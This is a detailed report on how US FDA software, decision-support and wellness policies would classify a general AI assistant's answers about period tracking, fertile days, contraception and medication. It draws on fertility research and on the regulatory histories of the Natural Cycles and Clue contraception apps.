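FDA revised this guidance twice in January 2026. The 6 January version relaxed the rules for professionals' software that recommends only one option. FDA had held that such software gives a directive and so fails the third criterion, but it now intends not to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Under this policy, an assistant could suggest a single likely diagnosis to a doctor without FDA enforcing those rules. On 29 January, FDA removed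 a leftover reference to time-critical decisions. Neither revision extended the exclusion to patients, so it would not cover an assistant that suggested the same diagnosis to the patient.

A general assistant doesn't qualify for the exclusion just because some of its users are doctors. The exclusion depends on whom the firm intends the function for, and the health modes are for consumers. Even a version for doctors might not qualify if it estimated ovulation from temperatures. FDA treats repeated measurements from a sensor as a pattern, and software that analyses a pattern doesn't qualify. FDA generally doesn't treat occasional readings of vital signs as a pattern, but it acknowledges a continuum between the two. One thermometer reading each morning falls somewhere in the middle, and a ring that measures temperature all night is closer to a pattern.

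### The general wellness policy of 2026

FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), also dated 6 January, covers low-risk products intended only for general wellness. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call it unusual that FDA made such substantial changes to both guidances without seeking public comment. The FDA commissioner presented the guidances as a way to promote AI innovation, but neither contains rules specific to AI. The decision-support guidance mentions AI techniques only in passing, as one method a maker might describe.

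The wellness policy permits two kinds of purpose. The first does not refer to any disease and must relate to weight, fitness, relaxation or stress, mental acuity, self-esteem, sleep or sexual function. Reproduction is not on the list, and FDA's example for sexual function is a claim to improve sexual performance, which has little to do with finding fertile days. The second links a healthy lifestyle to a chronic disease or condition, with wording such as "may help living well with" the condition. On this basis, an assistant could encourage a woman with a chronic condition to exercise, if the link is generally accepted in medicine. Conceiving and avoiding pregnancy do not fit this category because pregnancy is not a chronic disease.

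The word "only" is hard to apply to general assistants because FDA says the policy does not cover products with intended uses beyond general wellness. Taken literally, that would exclude any assistant that also writes letters, which is very unlikely to be FDA's aim. Several of FDA's examples describe a single software function, so it makes more sense to apply the test function by function. But a firm should not expect a sleep feature to bring the rest of a health mode under the policy.

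#### Sensors and notifications

The main additions in 2026 concern sensors and notifications. A wearable can now report estimates of measurements such as blood pressure as wellness information if, among other conditions, it does not pierce the skin, substitute for a device that FDA has authorised, or guide specific medical action. It may relate its readings to "sleep, activity, stress, recovery, or similar wellness domains". A maker's best argument for cycle tracking is that the menstrual cycle is a similar domain. That argument might work for a display of skin temperature over the month, but it is much weaker for a list of days on which to avoid sex, because the list would substitute for an authorised contraception app.

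A wellness product may also notify a user that seeing a health professional could be helpful. The notification must not name a disease, call the reading abnormal, include a clinical threshold or recommend treatment, and the product must not send continuing alerts to manage a disease. At a public briefing on the policy, FDA staff gave a sample notification that begins "Your resting heart rate was high over the past few days" and suggests checking with a doctor if this is unexpected. They said a product must not use colours or sounds to mark a reading as abnormal, but may use thresholds based on what is typical for the user.

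By analogy, an assistant could tell the example user that her latest cycle was longer than her usual and suggest that she mention it to a doctor, but it could not add that the cause might be polycystic ovary syndrome. A conventional app can keep to these limits because its maker writes each notification in advance. A language model composes a new message each time, and if the user asks "What could cause that?", a helpful answer will probably name a disease.

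#### Whether the risk is low

A product with a permitted purpose must also be low risk. The policy excludes anything invasive or implanted, and any technology that may endanger people unless specific regulatory controls are applied. Text on a screen is neither invasive nor implanted, but FDA also recommends considering whether it already regulates products of the same type. It gives the example of external devices that help a man keep an erection. Sexual function is on the list of permitted purposes, but these devices do not count as low risk because they can injure the user and FDA has special controls to address that danger.

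The same reasoning counts heavily against request E, because FDA already regulates software for contraception as a moderate-risk device with special controls. The new policy did not change that, and FDA staff said at the briefing that the agency did not intend to reclassify any device it had already authorised.

Whether request D involves "the same type" of software depends on how the type is defined. Help with conceiving belongs with contraception if the type is software that estimates fertile days, but not if it is contraceptive software. Either way, D is already outside the policy because its purpose is not on the list.

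### FDA's three lists

FDA's September 2022 software guidance may list functions that neither Congress nor the wellness policy covers. FDA's website still presented it as the current edition in September 2026. The guidance has separate lists of functions that are not devices, functions under enforcement discretion and functions that FDA actively regulates, though FDA says none of the lists is complete. They contain no example about menstrual cycles, ovulation or contraception, so sorting the fertility requests requires some analogy to the examples they do contain.

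The first list includes note-taking, medical reference works and tools that help patients think of questions for their doctor. It also includes software for recording measurements, such as weight or blood pressure, to share with a professional later. Software that parents use to track a healthy baby's sleep and feeding is not a device either. Recording period dates is very similar to these functions.

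The functions under enforcement discretion go a little further. FDA includes software that shows trends in vital signs, naming body temperature as one of them, or in "personal health incidents", such as how often someone has been in hospital. The category also covers medication reminders, reports on drug interactions, and screening recommendations that come from established authorities and take account of the user's age and sex. In general, these functions help people manage their own health without suggesting a specific treatment.

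The FDA actively regulates software that analyses a patient's information to give a lay user a patient-specific diagnosis or treatment recommendation. It also regulates software that makes a phone or computer work like an existing medical device. This second category matters for request E because an assistant that tells a woman which days are safe for unprotected sex performs the same function as a contraception app, even though it needs no sensor or attachment.

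### Is a chatbot's answer a checklist?

Request C is the hardest to classify. One entry under enforcement discretion is software that uses "a checklist of common signs and symptoms" to list possible conditions and advise the user when to see a professional. Another is a questionnaire that recommends a suitable type of health care facility. A general assistant might produce much the same result as the checklist software if it answered the example user's question with five possible causes of pelvic pain and the signs that she should see a doctor.

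A firm can reasonably argue that the entry covers its assistant. FDA says it looks at what software does, and the entry doesn't specify how the software must produce the list. Using personal details doesn't automatically take a function out of the more lightly regulated categories. Educational software can select information to suit a patient's characteristics and still fall within the list of non-devices.

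However, a checklist limits what can go in and what can come out. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, and a doctor could check the result for every one before the product goes on sale. Nobody can do that for free text, because the example user can describe her pain in any words and the assistant may combine them with five cycles of dates, her temperatures and her medical records. A checklist also ends once it has produced its list, while a chatbot user can go on to ask which cause is most likely in her case, and the assistant may pick one.

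The checklist entry therefore seems to fit some answers but not others. A general list of causes, given in reply to a bare question, is close to what FDA had in mind. An answer saying that a user's records point to endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere, is a patient-specific diagnosis. The same assistant may give both answers, but FDA classifies functions by their purpose rather than classifying each reply. To rely on the entry, a firm would need to offer a function that reliably stops at the general list. A health mode that invites users to connect their records and discuss what their symptoms might mean does more than that, so it is probably regulated.

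A reviewer can roughly judge how the device rules apply to an assistant by asking about the pain three times: in a new chat with no history, with the diary and records connected, and with a follow-up asking for the single most likely cause. If only the first answer resembles a checklist, the firm has a weak claim to enforcement discretion for the function as a whole.

### Requests A to F

The table assumes that the firm intends each function, which is often harder to prove than the function's category. For plain chat with no health features or advertising, the analysis may never reach these categories.

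| Request | Likely category | Main reason | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Store these dates | Not a device | Note-taking and recording are on the non-device list | High |
| B. Show me the trend | Enforcement discretion for temperature; for cycle lengths, the same or not a device | Trends in vital signs are on the discretionary list, but cycle lengths are on none | High for temperature, medium for cycle lengths |
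| C. What could be causing this pain? | Enforcement discretion for a general list; regulated device for a personal diagnosis | FDA treats symptom checklists and patient-specific diagnosis differently | Medium |
| D. Which days are best for conceiving? | Probably a device, but FDA might not enforce the rules | Reproduction is not a wellness purpose, and no list mentions fertile days | Low |
| E. Is tonight safe without contraception? | Regulated device | FDA already regulates contraception software | High |
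| F. Should I change the dose of my medicine? | Regulated device | The answer is a patient-specific treatment recommendation | High |

Request B stays in its category only while the assistant shows what the user has logged, such as the trend in her morning temperatures. If the assistant marks the day she probably ovulated, it has begun to answer request D.

The best argument for leniency on D comes from another enforcement discretion entry, which covers simple calculations that clinicians routinely make. FDA's examples include a delivery date estimator, which, like a calendar estimate of fertile days, can work by simple arithmetic from the first day of a woman's last period. A mistake about the best days to conceive may delay pregnancy by a month, a fairly small harm. But the entry is for clinicians, who can recognise an implausible result. The example user may not, and she may also treat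 every day outside the suggested dates as safe, even though she asked only about conceiving. FDA gives no example of D itself, so either answer is defensible.

Request F is easier to classify. FDA's decision-support guidance (2026) includes an example of software that calculates an insulin dose for a patient with diabetes from her meals, blood sugar and expected exercise. FDA classes this software as a device, partly because it is not intended for a professional. The wellness policy also excludes products whose results people are meant to use to decide on a dose. An assistant can still remind the example user to take the dose her doctor prescribed, which comes under enforcement discretion, or show her the dose printed in a reference work. Advising her to take more or less moves the assistant into the regulated category.

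### When one conversation crosses the categories

The six requests can come up in the same conversation. Suppose the example user types in the first day of her period and asks for a chart of her temperatures. The assistant stores the date, draws the chart and adds, without being asked, that she probably ovulated last Wednesday. She asks whether that means tonight is safe, and it answers yes. In two short replies, the assistant has moved from a function that is not a device to one that FDA actively regulates, and nothing on the screen marks the change.

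Congress anticipated products that combine device and non-device functions, though not this particular combination. Under section 520(o)(2), FDA may not regulate a non-device software function just because the same product also contains a device function. FDA may still assess how the non-device function affects the safety and effectiveness of the device function. FDA applies the same approach to functions under enforcement discretion. If a firm asked FDA to authorise the contraception function in an assistant, FDA would not separately review the storage of dates or the temperature chart.

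The firm would still have to examine those functions itself, first asking whether each one affects the function under review and then whether the effect could increase risk or worsen performance. FDA suggests checking, for example, whether another function supplies data for a critical calculation, whether the two share code or memory, and whether their results appear on the same screen. All three could well be true of a general assistant. Its advice about tonight depends on the stored dates, so if an old entry drops out of a long conversation, the estimate of fertile days may change. Storing dates is not a device function, but this failure would belong in the firm's hazard analysis and its submission to FDA.

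FDA also advises makers to separate the device function from the others as much as possible, for instance in the code and data. This is practical for a period tracker that has a calendar in one module and a contraception calculator in another. A language model can't be divided this way, because the same network writes both recipes and fertility advice, and retraining it to improve one may alter the other. A firm can still separate some of the software around the model, such as the database that stores cycle dates. Where separation is impossible, FDA does not forbid the product, but it expects the maker to explain how the functions depend on one another and to add controls that reduce the risk.

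Any authorisation would cover only the function that FDA had reviewed. A company could truthfully advertise an authorised contraception function while the same chat box also answered questions about pain and medicine, a use FDA had never reviewed. Users would need a way to tell which replies came from the authorised function, and an ordinary chat window doesn't provide one.

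## How fertile days are estimated and where the estimate fails

Requests D and E both depend on when the example user will next ovulate. Nobody can know that day in advance, so an assistant has to estimate it from her log. Some entries help to predict ovulation, while others show only that it has already happened.

### Ovulation and the six fertile days

A menstrual cycle begins on the first day of a period. In its first part, the follicular phase, an egg matures in one of the ovaries. Ovulation is the release of that egg. In the luteal phase, which lasts from ovulation until the next period, the ovary makes more progesterone, a hormone that prepares the womb for pregnancy and slightly raises body temperature. Most fertile days come before ovulation. Sperm can fertilise an egg for only about 12 to 24 hours after ovulation, but they can survive in the woman's body for three to five days beforehand,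 according to *Predictive Factors of Conception and the Cumulative Pregnancy Rate in Subfertile Couples*.

The main evidence for a six-day fertile window comes from *Timing of Sexual Intercourse in Relation to Ovulation* (Wilcox, Weinberg and Baird, 1995), which followed 221 healthy women in North Carolina who had just stopped using contraception. The women collected urine every morning and recorded when they had sex. The researchers dated ovulation from a sudden drop in the ratio of oestrogen to progesterone products in the urine. They detected pregnancy from human chorionic gonadotropin (hCG), a hormone that appears around the time an embryo implants in the womb. In the 625 cycles they analysed, 192 pregnancies began, and in every case the couple had had sex on at least one of the six days ending on the day of ovulation. None of the 31 cycles without sex on those days led to pregnancy.

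| Day of sex | Estimated chance of conception |
|---|---|
| 5 days before ovulation | 10% |
| 4 days before | 16% |
| 3 days before | 14% |
| 2 days before | 27% |
| 1 day before | 31% |
| Day of ovulation | 33% |

These figures are rough, with standard errors of six to nine percentage points, and about a third of the pregnancies did not end in a live birth. The study also could not rule out a chance of pregnancy of up to 12% on the day before the window or the day after it. Still, the chance is clearly highest in the last three days of the window.

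### How much the window moves

The common rule that ovulation comes 14 days before the next period is unreliable for any one cycle. In *The timing of the “fertile window” in the menstrual cycle*, Wilcox, Dunson and Baird (2000) found 69 cycles that lasted exactly 28 days. Ovulation came 14 days before the next period in only 10% of them, and the interval ranged from 7 to 19 days. On every day from day 6 to day 21 of the cycle, a woman had at least a 10% chance of being in her fertile window.

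Apps have since provided far more data. *Real-world menstrual cycle characteristics of more than 600,000 menstrual cycles* (Bull, Rowland and colleagues, 2019) used records from Natural Cycles, a company that sells a contraception app and employs some of the researchers. The average cycle lasted 29.3 days, with a follicular phase of 16.9 days and a luteal phase of 12.4 days. Longer cycles were mainly due to later ovulation. The researchers left out almost half of the recorded cycles because the app's algorithm had detected no ovulation, usually for lack of temperature readings. Real variation may therefore be greater.

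Regular periods don't guarantee regular ovulation. *Prospective 1-year assessment of within-woman variability of follicular and luteal phase lengths* (2024) followed 53 healthy women whose cycles were normal when they joined. Within a year, 55% of them had more than one luteal phase shorter than 10 days, and 17% had at least one cycle without ovulation. A log of period dates would have shown almost none of this, because 98% of the cycles were normal in length.

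### Methods that predict and methods that confirm

| Method | What the user logs | What the entries can show |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | First day of each period | Predicts fertile days from past cycles |
| Cervical mucus | Vaginal secretions each day | Signals that ovulation is approaching, then that it has probably passed |
| Urine hormone tests | Luteinising hormone (LH), sometimes also oestrogen | Predict ovulation, in the case of LH by about a day |
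| Temperature | A reading on waking, or a sensor's readings overnight | Confirms ovulation afterwards |
| Combined | Two or more of these | Can do both |

Calendar methods need the least effort, and an assistant can apply them to any list of dates. *Fertility Awareness Methods*, in Family Planning: A Global Handbook for Providers, describes two. In the calendar rhythm method, a woman subtracts 18 from the length of her shortest recent cycle to find the first fertile day and 11 from the length of her longest to find the last. In the Standard Days Method, she treats days 8 to 19 of every cycle as fertile, provided that most of her cycles last 26 to 32 days. The handbook calls for at least six months of records before a woman relies on the calendar rhythm method, and MSD Manuals bases the same subtraction on 12 cycles. Many apps require less data. The apps tested in *Plausibility of Menstrual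 Cycle Apps Claiming to Support Conception* used as few as one to three past cycles, or assumed a 28-day cycle if they had no better data. Some also let users record mucus or temperature without using either to predict the fertile days.

A temperature record can't show in advance when the fertile window will start, because body temperature rises just after ovulation, by 0.2 to 0.5°C. The handbook tells women who use temperature for contraception to wait until it has stayed up for three full days. Wearable sensors save users from taking readings, but they detect the same rise. Thigpen, Patel and Zhang (2025), in *Oura Ring as a Tool for Ovulation Detection*, compared their company's ring with user-reported LH tests. The ring's ovulation date was off by 1.26 days on average, much closer than the 3.44 days for a calendar estimate, but the ring can date ovulation only after it has happened. A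 sensor may also miss the rise. *Modern fertility awareness methods*, a study of wrist devices, found the expected two-level temperature pattern in 82% of cycles.

LH tests detect a hormone surge that occurs shortly before ovulation, so by the time a test turns positive, four of the six fertile days may have passed. Some home monitors also measure a product of oestrogen, which rises as the egg matures, and use it to show "high" fertility before the LH peak, as *A Comparison of Two Hormonal Fertility Monitoring Systems for Ovulation Detection* explains. A negative LH test does not rule out conception. In the Japanese study *Coital Frequency and the Probability of Pregnancy in Couples Trying to Conceive*, 73 of 319 cycles had no positive LH result, and eight of those ended in conception.

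Checking cervical mucus is free and gives earlier warning of ovulation. The mucus becomes clear, slippery and stretchy as ovulation approaches, but infections and some medicines can also change it. People using the symptothermal method track both mucus and temperature, and treat the fertile days as over only once both signs indicate it.

Wearables also combine signals, such as temperature, heart rate and breathing. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The diagnostic accuracy of wearable digital technology in detecting fertility window*, pooled 27 studies and put accuracy at 88% for wearables, 88% for hormone monitors, 75% for self-taken temperature and 72% for calendars. They rated the quality of the evidence on wearables as very low. For contraception, sensitivity is more informative than accuracy, and the wearables' sensitivity of 79% suggests that the devices missed about a fifth of the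 fertile time.

### Working through five logged cycles

The example user's cycles lasted 27, 31, 28, 33 and 29 days, an average of 29.6. The simplest calculation subtracts 14 from the average, which puts ovulation near day 16 and the fertile window at days 11 to 16. The calendar rhythm method subtracts 18 from the shortest cycle and 11 from the longest, which puts the fertile window at days 9 to 22.

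Suppose a woman has had cycles of both 27 and 33 days in the past five months. If her next cycle lasts 33 days with a luteal phase of 14 days, she ovulates on day 19 and her true fertile window is days 14 to 19. If it lasts 27 days with the same luteal phase, she ovulates on day 13 and the window is days 8 to 13.

| Method | Days it marks as fertile | Missed in the 33-day cycle | Missed in the 27-day cycle |
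|---|---|---|---|
| Average minus 14 | 11 to 16 | 17, 18, 19 | 8, 9, 10 |
| Calendar rhythm | 9 to 22 | None | 8 |
| Standard Days | 8 to 19 | None | None |

The three days that the first method misses in the long cycle are her most fertile. Standard Days does best here, but partly by luck. If the luteal phase lasts 12 days, which is closer to the average that Bull and colleagues found, she ovulates on day 21 of the 33-day cycle and Standard Days misses the last two fertile days. If it lasts 16 days in the 27-day cycle, the fertile window moves to days 6 to 11 and all three methods miss its start. She is also a doubtful candidate for either contraceptive method, because she has one cycle too few for the first and one of her five cycles is outside the range for the second.

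Her irregularity is quite ordinary. Her cycle length typically changes by four days from one cycle to the next, which Thigpen and colleagues class as moderately irregular. For women in that group, their calendar estimate, which assumes a slightly shorter luteal phase, came within two days of ovulation only 44% of the time. Commercial apps haven't done much better. For four of the five invented women in *Period tracker applications*, 8% of the apps' predictions were exactly right and 67% were two to nine days early.

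Gaps in the log can distort the estimate more than the choice of formula does. *A generative, predictive model for menstrual cycle lengths* (Li, Urteaga and colleagues, 2021) presents a model that allows for periods users forgot to record, because a skipped entry makes two cycles look like one long one. If the example user had failed to log the period between her 28-day and 33-day cycles, her record would show a 61-day cycle. Her average would rise to 37 days, and subtracting 14 would put the window at days 18 to 23. In an ordinary 29-day cycle with a 14-day luteal phase, the real window is days 10 to 15, so the estimate would miss all of it.

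### Why conceiving tolerates an error that contraception does not

If the example user is trying to conceive, she can act on the rough estimate of days 11 to 16 and lose little. The model that Wilcox and colleagues fitted to the North Carolina data treats each fertile day with sex as a separate chance of conceiving. It caps the total chance at 37% per cycle because most cycles could not produce a pregnancy however often the couple had sex. Under this model, sex every day from day 11 to day 16 of the 33-day cycle would give her about a 27% chance of conceiving, compared with 37% if she had sex every day of the fertile window. In the 27-day cycle she would lose almost nothing, because days 11, 12 and 13 are the three best days for conceiving.

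She may not need the estimate. In the same model, untimed sex every other day gives a 33% chance of pregnancy, and in their later paper Wilcox and colleagues advise couples who want a baby to have sex two or three times a week so that they don't need to predict fertile days. Timing matters more for couples who have sex less often, since once a week gives only a 15% chance. For them, a wrong answer to request D could waste several months, which a woman with little time left to conceive may not consider a small harm.

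For request E, the same estimate fails badly. If she asks on day 18 of the 33-day cycle, the first method puts her two days past the window, so the answer is yes. Her chance of conceiving that night is about 31%. She can't undo the mistake by waiting another month, and she takes the risk again every time she relies on the answer. Even in the 27-day cycle, where the estimate worked well for conceiving, days 8, 9 and 10 would have counted as safe, though her chance of conceiving was 10 to 16% on each.

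An assistant therefore can't answer E by reversing its answer to D. A good answer to D can leave out a day with a 10% chance of conception because better days are coming, but a good answer to E has to include every day that might be fertile. This is why the contraceptive rules mark 12 or 14 days to cover a six-day window. Even so, the Global Handbook for Providers reports that about 12 in 100 women become pregnant in their first year of ordinary use of Standard Days, and 5 in 100 if they follow it perfectly. For the symptothermal method, the figures are 2 in 100 and fewer than 1 in 100. All four figures come from couples who volunteered for research.

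The temperatures that the example user logs every morning are a better basis for answering E than her average cycle length. On day 18, her temperature would not yet have risen. Under the handbook's temperature rule, every day from the start of her period counts as fertile until the rise has lasted three full days, so the answer would be no until about day 23. Many couples would find this restriction hard to live with. But an assistant that used only the dates would have given her the wrong answer, even though the thread also contained the temperatures it needed to give the right one.

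### When past cycles are a poor guide

All the calendar rules assume that the next cycle will resemble the recent ones. For some women it won't, and a list of dates may not show why.

After childbirth, a woman may have no recent cycles on which to base an estimate, yet she can become pregnant before her first period returns. *Optimizing maternal and neonatal outcomes with postpartum contraception* reports that in women who don't breastfeed, the first ovulation occurs on average 45 to 94 days after delivery, and the earliest recorded case was at 25 days. Breastfeeding delays ovulation by a variable amount. *Appendix F*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, advises waiting for at least three periods and a return to regular cycles before using a calendar method, or four periods for Standard Days. After a miscarriage or abortion, most women ovulate before their next period,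 and the agency advises waiting for at least one period. An assistant that based new predictions on cycles logged before the pregnancy would be using the wrong data.

Hormonal contraception creates a similar problem because bleeding on the combined pill follows the packet's schedule. Months of regular 28-day entries therefore don't show when a woman will ovulate after she stops. Responses to these hormones vary widely between women, according to *Potential biomarkers to predict return to fertility after discontinuation of female contraceptives*. The Global Handbook for Providers advises women to wait until their next period after stopping before they start the Standard Days method, and those who used injections to wait at least until their next injection would have been due. It also advises waiting after taking emergency contraceptive pills.

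For women with polycystic ovary syndrome, even accurate period dates may not predict the next ovulation, which may come very late or not at all. Thigpen and colleagues did not report results for women with the syndrome, but in users whose cycles typically varied by more than seven days, the calendar estimate was off by 6.63 days on average, which is longer than the fertile window. The ring's average error in that group was 1.48 days. Assuming that sensors solve the problem would be risky, because only two of the 13 wearable studies that Shi and colleagues reviewed listed women with the syndrome among their participants.

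In perimenopause, the years leading up to the last period, regular cycles become erratic. Li, Gibson and colleagues (2023), in *Menstrual cycle length variation by demographic characteristics*, examined 165,668 cycles from a study of Apple users. The standard deviation of a woman's own cycle lengths was 3.8 days at ages 35 to 39, 5.4 days at 45 to 49, and 11.2 days above 50. A long record of regular cycles can be misleading at this stage, because the older entries pull the estimate of fertile days towards a pattern that has ended.

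Some medicines can also make cycles irregular. The handbook's list includes some antidepressants, thyroid drugs and long-term use of ibuprofen. The example user, who logs pelvic pain, may well be taking ibuprofen, and a general assistant is more likely than a period tracker to have that information.

### How software infers a pregnancy or its loss

The simplest sign of pregnancy in a log is a missing period. If the example user has recorded no period by day 34, her cycle is already longer than any of the previous five. That is weak evidence of pregnancy, because she may have ovulated late or forgotten to log. Wilcox and colleagues found that even women with regular cycles had a 1 to 6% chance of being in their fertile window on the day their period was due, so a user whose period is late may be pregnant or may still be able to conceive in that cycle.

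Temperature makes the inference much stronger. The luteal phase varies less than the follicular phase, and in the Natural Cycles data 95% of luteal phases lasted between 7 and 17 days. If her temperatures show ovulation on day 19, her period should come by about day 36. If it hasn't come by then and her temperature is still raised, pregnancy is a likely explanation.

Continuous sensors may let software infer pregnancy before a period is late. In *Feasibility of continuous distal body temperature for passive, early pregnancy detection*, Grant and Smarr (2022) looked back at temperature data from rings worn by 30 women who had become pregnant. Night-time temperatures reached unusually high levels a median of 5.5 days after the sex that the women believed had led to conception, about nine days before their positive pregnancy tests. But every woman in the study was pregnant, so the study could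 not measure how often the method would raise a false alarm, for instance during an illness.

Other software uses less obvious data. *Predicting pregnancy using large-scale data from a women's health tracking mobile application* (Liu, Shi and Wu, 2018) used logs from 65,276 users of Clue to estimate who would become pregnant. Of the tenth of women with the highest predicted chances, 89% were likely to conceive within six cycles, compared with 27% of the lowest tenth. A team that includes Apple researchers has trained a model on activity, walking and heart measurements from watches and phones. *Beyond Sensor Data* (Erturk, Kamran and colleagues, 2025) gives current pregnancy as an example of a health state that such data could help detect, with changes in gait as one possible clue. A woman who withholds her period dates from an assistant but shares her step data may still reveal information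 about a pregnancy.

Pregnancy loss is harder to recognise. In the North Carolina study, 48 of the 199 pregnancies detected by hormone tests ended within six weeks of the last period. In a log of dates alone, many of these would look like a slightly long cycle. A positive test followed by bleeding is a much clearer sign, as is a ten-week gap before regular periods resume. Even then, the dates can't distinguish a miscarriage from an abortion, or either from two months of forgotten entries. A general assistant rarely has only the dates, because the user may also have told it that she felt sick, asked where to buy a test or cancelled an appointment. Those messages can show what happened when the dates can't, and they could also expose her to legal risk where abortion is a crime.

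## What regulators required of period and contraception apps

Five years before ChatGPT was released, regulators were deciding what a company must prove before it can sell an app as contraception. The first app they considered was Natural Cycles, made by the Swedish company of the same name. A user enters her period dates and a temperature reading each morning, and the app marks the day green (not fertile) or red (use protection or abstain). In effect, it answers request E every day.

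### Certification in Europe

Natural Cycles told the UK's Advertising Standards Authority that it had marketed the app as a contraceptive since February 2017. No government agency approved the app first. Makers of such devices in the EU go to a notified body, an organisation that checks devices against EU rules. A German notified body certified Natural Cycles, according to the Swedish Medical Products Agency's *The assessment of Natural Cycles is completed*. The app went into class IIb, the second-highest EU risk class, which also includes condoms, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *‘Misleading’ ad for contraceptive app banned by advertising watchdog*. The certificate covered software that predicts the fertile window "for contraceptive or conceptive planning", so it didn't separate request D from request E, although FDA later did.

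### FDA's De Novo decision

Natural Cycles filed a De Novo request in September 2017 because there was no contraception app on the US market to compare its own with. FDA granted the request on 10 August 2018 and created a new Class II device type, "software application for contraception", in section 884.5370 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The type covers software that analyses a woman's own data, such as temperatures or cycle dates, to tell fertile from non-fertile days and gives her recommendations about contraception. The definition does not require a coloured calendar or a particular kind of algorithm, so a chatbot that takes five cycle lengths and answers request E does what it describes. FDA would still have to show that the firm intended this use.

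The evidence came from the app's customers, with no comparison group. Innolitics' *DEN170052 · Natural Cycles Nordic AB*, a copy of FDA's decision summary, describes a study of 15,570 women aged 18 to 45 who used the app for contraception between September 2017 and April 2018. The company counted 475 pregnancies, which it learned of through tests, emails to users and the app's algorithm.

To turn a count like that into a failure rate, researchers use the Pearl Index, the number of pregnancies per 100 women using a method for one year. They add up the time that every woman spent in the study, so two women who each took part for six months make one woman-year. The Natural Cycles users contributed 7,353 woman-years:

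475 ÷ 7,353 × 100 = 6.5

That is the app's Pearl Index for typical use, which includes every pregnancy whatever its cause. The company also calculated a worst case of 584 pregnancies and an index of 7.9 by adding women who had left with unknown pregnancy status and women whose data suggested a possible pregnancy. A Pearl Index usually falls the longer a study lasts, because the most fertile couples tend to conceive early and leave. The average woman contributed less than six months, so the app's index is hard to compare with one from a longer study.

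Two lower figures separate the software's errors from its users' behaviour. The method failure rate, which counts only pregnancies from unprotected sex on days the app had wrongly marked green, was 0.6. The perfect-use index, which adds pregnancies from protection that failed on red days, was 1. The 475 pregnancies therefore came mainly from what couples did on red days, not from the algorithm's errors. On those days, a quarter of the women the company surveyed relied on withdrawal and 4% used nothing. A test that checked only whether an assistant had picked the right days would miss most such pregnancies.

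The average also combined groups with very different results. Women who had used hormonal contraception in the 60 days before starting had a typical-use index of 8.6, compared with 5.0 for those who had used none in the year before. FDA's summary lists this as a limitation of the device.

#### The special controls

FDA named only one health risk, unintended pregnancy, and set four special controls to reduce it. Any later contraception app must meet them too. FindLaw's *Software application for contraception* carries the text of the regulation, which in plainer words requires:

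1. **Clinical testing** that demonstrates contraceptive effectiveness in the people the software is for.
2. **Human factors testing** that shows users can tell from the directions alone whether they belong to that group, and can use the app correctly.
3. **Software verification, validation and hazard analysis**, including a process for managing security flaws and a technical description that covers the fertility algorithm and the alerts for entries outside the expected range.
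4. **Labelling** that states the hardware and operating system needed, explains what to enter and how to read the results, and summarises the clinical study, with a comparison to other contraceptives on the market. It must also warn that no method is 100% effective, that the user needs other contraception or abstinence on the days the app specifies, that certain factors reduce accuracy, and that the app doesn't protect against sexually transmitted infections.

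FDA was fairly lenient about the second control. It accepted usage data showing that 98.9% of users were between 18 and 45, and survey answers from women who had used no protection on red days, 2% of whom had not known that red meant fertile. Users' ages are weak evidence of whether a woman with irregular cycles, or with an illness that makes pregnancy dangerous, would recognise that the app might not suit her.

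### Clue Birth Control

The second authorisation is a closer precedent for a general assistant because the software worked from dates alone. FDA cleared Clue Birth Control, a feature of the Clue period tracker, in February 2021 through a 510(k) submission that compared it with an existing device, Natural Cycles. The evidence was a Georgetown University trial of the same algorithm that followed women for up to 13 cycles each. The table uses FDA's summaries as Innolitics reproduces them.

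| | Natural Cycles, 2018 | Clue Birth Control, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| What the user enters | Period dates, daily temperature, optional test results | Start dates of periods |
| Who it is for | Women 18 and over; less suitable if cycles are under 21 or over 35 days | Women 18 to 45 whose last 12 cycles lasted 20 to 40 days and varied by no more than 9 |
| Women studied | 15,570 | 718 |
| Perfect-use Pearl Index | 1 | 0.8 |
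| Typical-use Pearl Index (95% interval) | 6.5 (5.9 to 7.1) | 5.2 (3.4 to 7.7) |
| Worst case | 7.9 | 12 |

Medtech Insight's *Clue Faces Competitor Scrutiny On Entry Into Birth Control App Space* reports that Natural Cycles publicly questioned whether its new rival was as effective. The figures can't show whether it is, because Clue's interval includes Natural Cycles' result, and in a trial of 718 women, a few dozen unknown outcomes were enough to more than double the worst case. The central figure of 5.2 is also slightly uncertain, since the counts in FDA's summary, 25 pregnancies in 509 woman-years, work out at 4.9.

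The FDA accepted so little data only from a restricted group of users. Women had to answer a set of questions before the feature gave them any predictions, and those who had recently been pregnant or stopped hormonal contraception had to wait at least three full cycles. The example user's cycles, which range from 27 to 33 days, are well within the limits, but she could not have used Clue Birth Control because she has logged five cycles, not the required twelve. A general assistant given the same five cycles will probably do the calculation for her unless its developer has trained it not to.

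Clue seems to have made little use of its clearance. Tech.eu's *Period tracking startup Clue is bleeding staff and cuts its workforce* (2023) reported that the product had already missed its planned 2022 launch by January 2023, when the company cut about a quarter of its staff, including its chief medical officer. By August 2026, the topics listed in Clue's *How can we help?* included conception, pregnancy and perimenopause but not birth control, and Clue's App Store listing says the app "should not be used as a contraceptive". However, the *DEVICE* entry for Clue Birth Control in AccessGUDID, the US government's register of medical devices, lists it as in commercial distribution. The entry is probably out of date, though Clue does not appear to have announced a cancellation.

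### Wearables and machine learning

FDA later cleared Natural Cycles to take temperatures from two wearables, the Oura Ring in June 2021 (Innolitics, *K202897 · Natural Cycles Nordic AB*) and the Apple Watch in August 2023 (FDA letter, 2023). Other clearances followed in 2024 and 2025.

The clearance of 17 July 2026 is the most instructive for AI. In it, FDA (2026) accepted a machine-learning model as part of the fertility algorithm. The older statistical algorithm still processes the data first. The new model then estimates the probabilities of ovulation and menstruation, and a third component selects either the older algorithm's result or the new model's for each woman in each cycle. The company trained the model on data from its own users and set aside a fifth of them for testing. FDA's summary describes the model as "locked", meaning that the same input always produces the same output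 and that use doesn't change the model.

The company tested the new algorithm against the old one on 1,031,706 cycles. In about a tenth of these, the user had logged LH urine tests. The company hid those results from both algorithms and used them to work out the true fertile days. The new algorithm marked 99.42% of these days red, compared with 99.26% for the old one. It wrongly marked one fertile day green in about 29 cycles. It placed ovulation within two days of the LH date in 88.85% of cycles.

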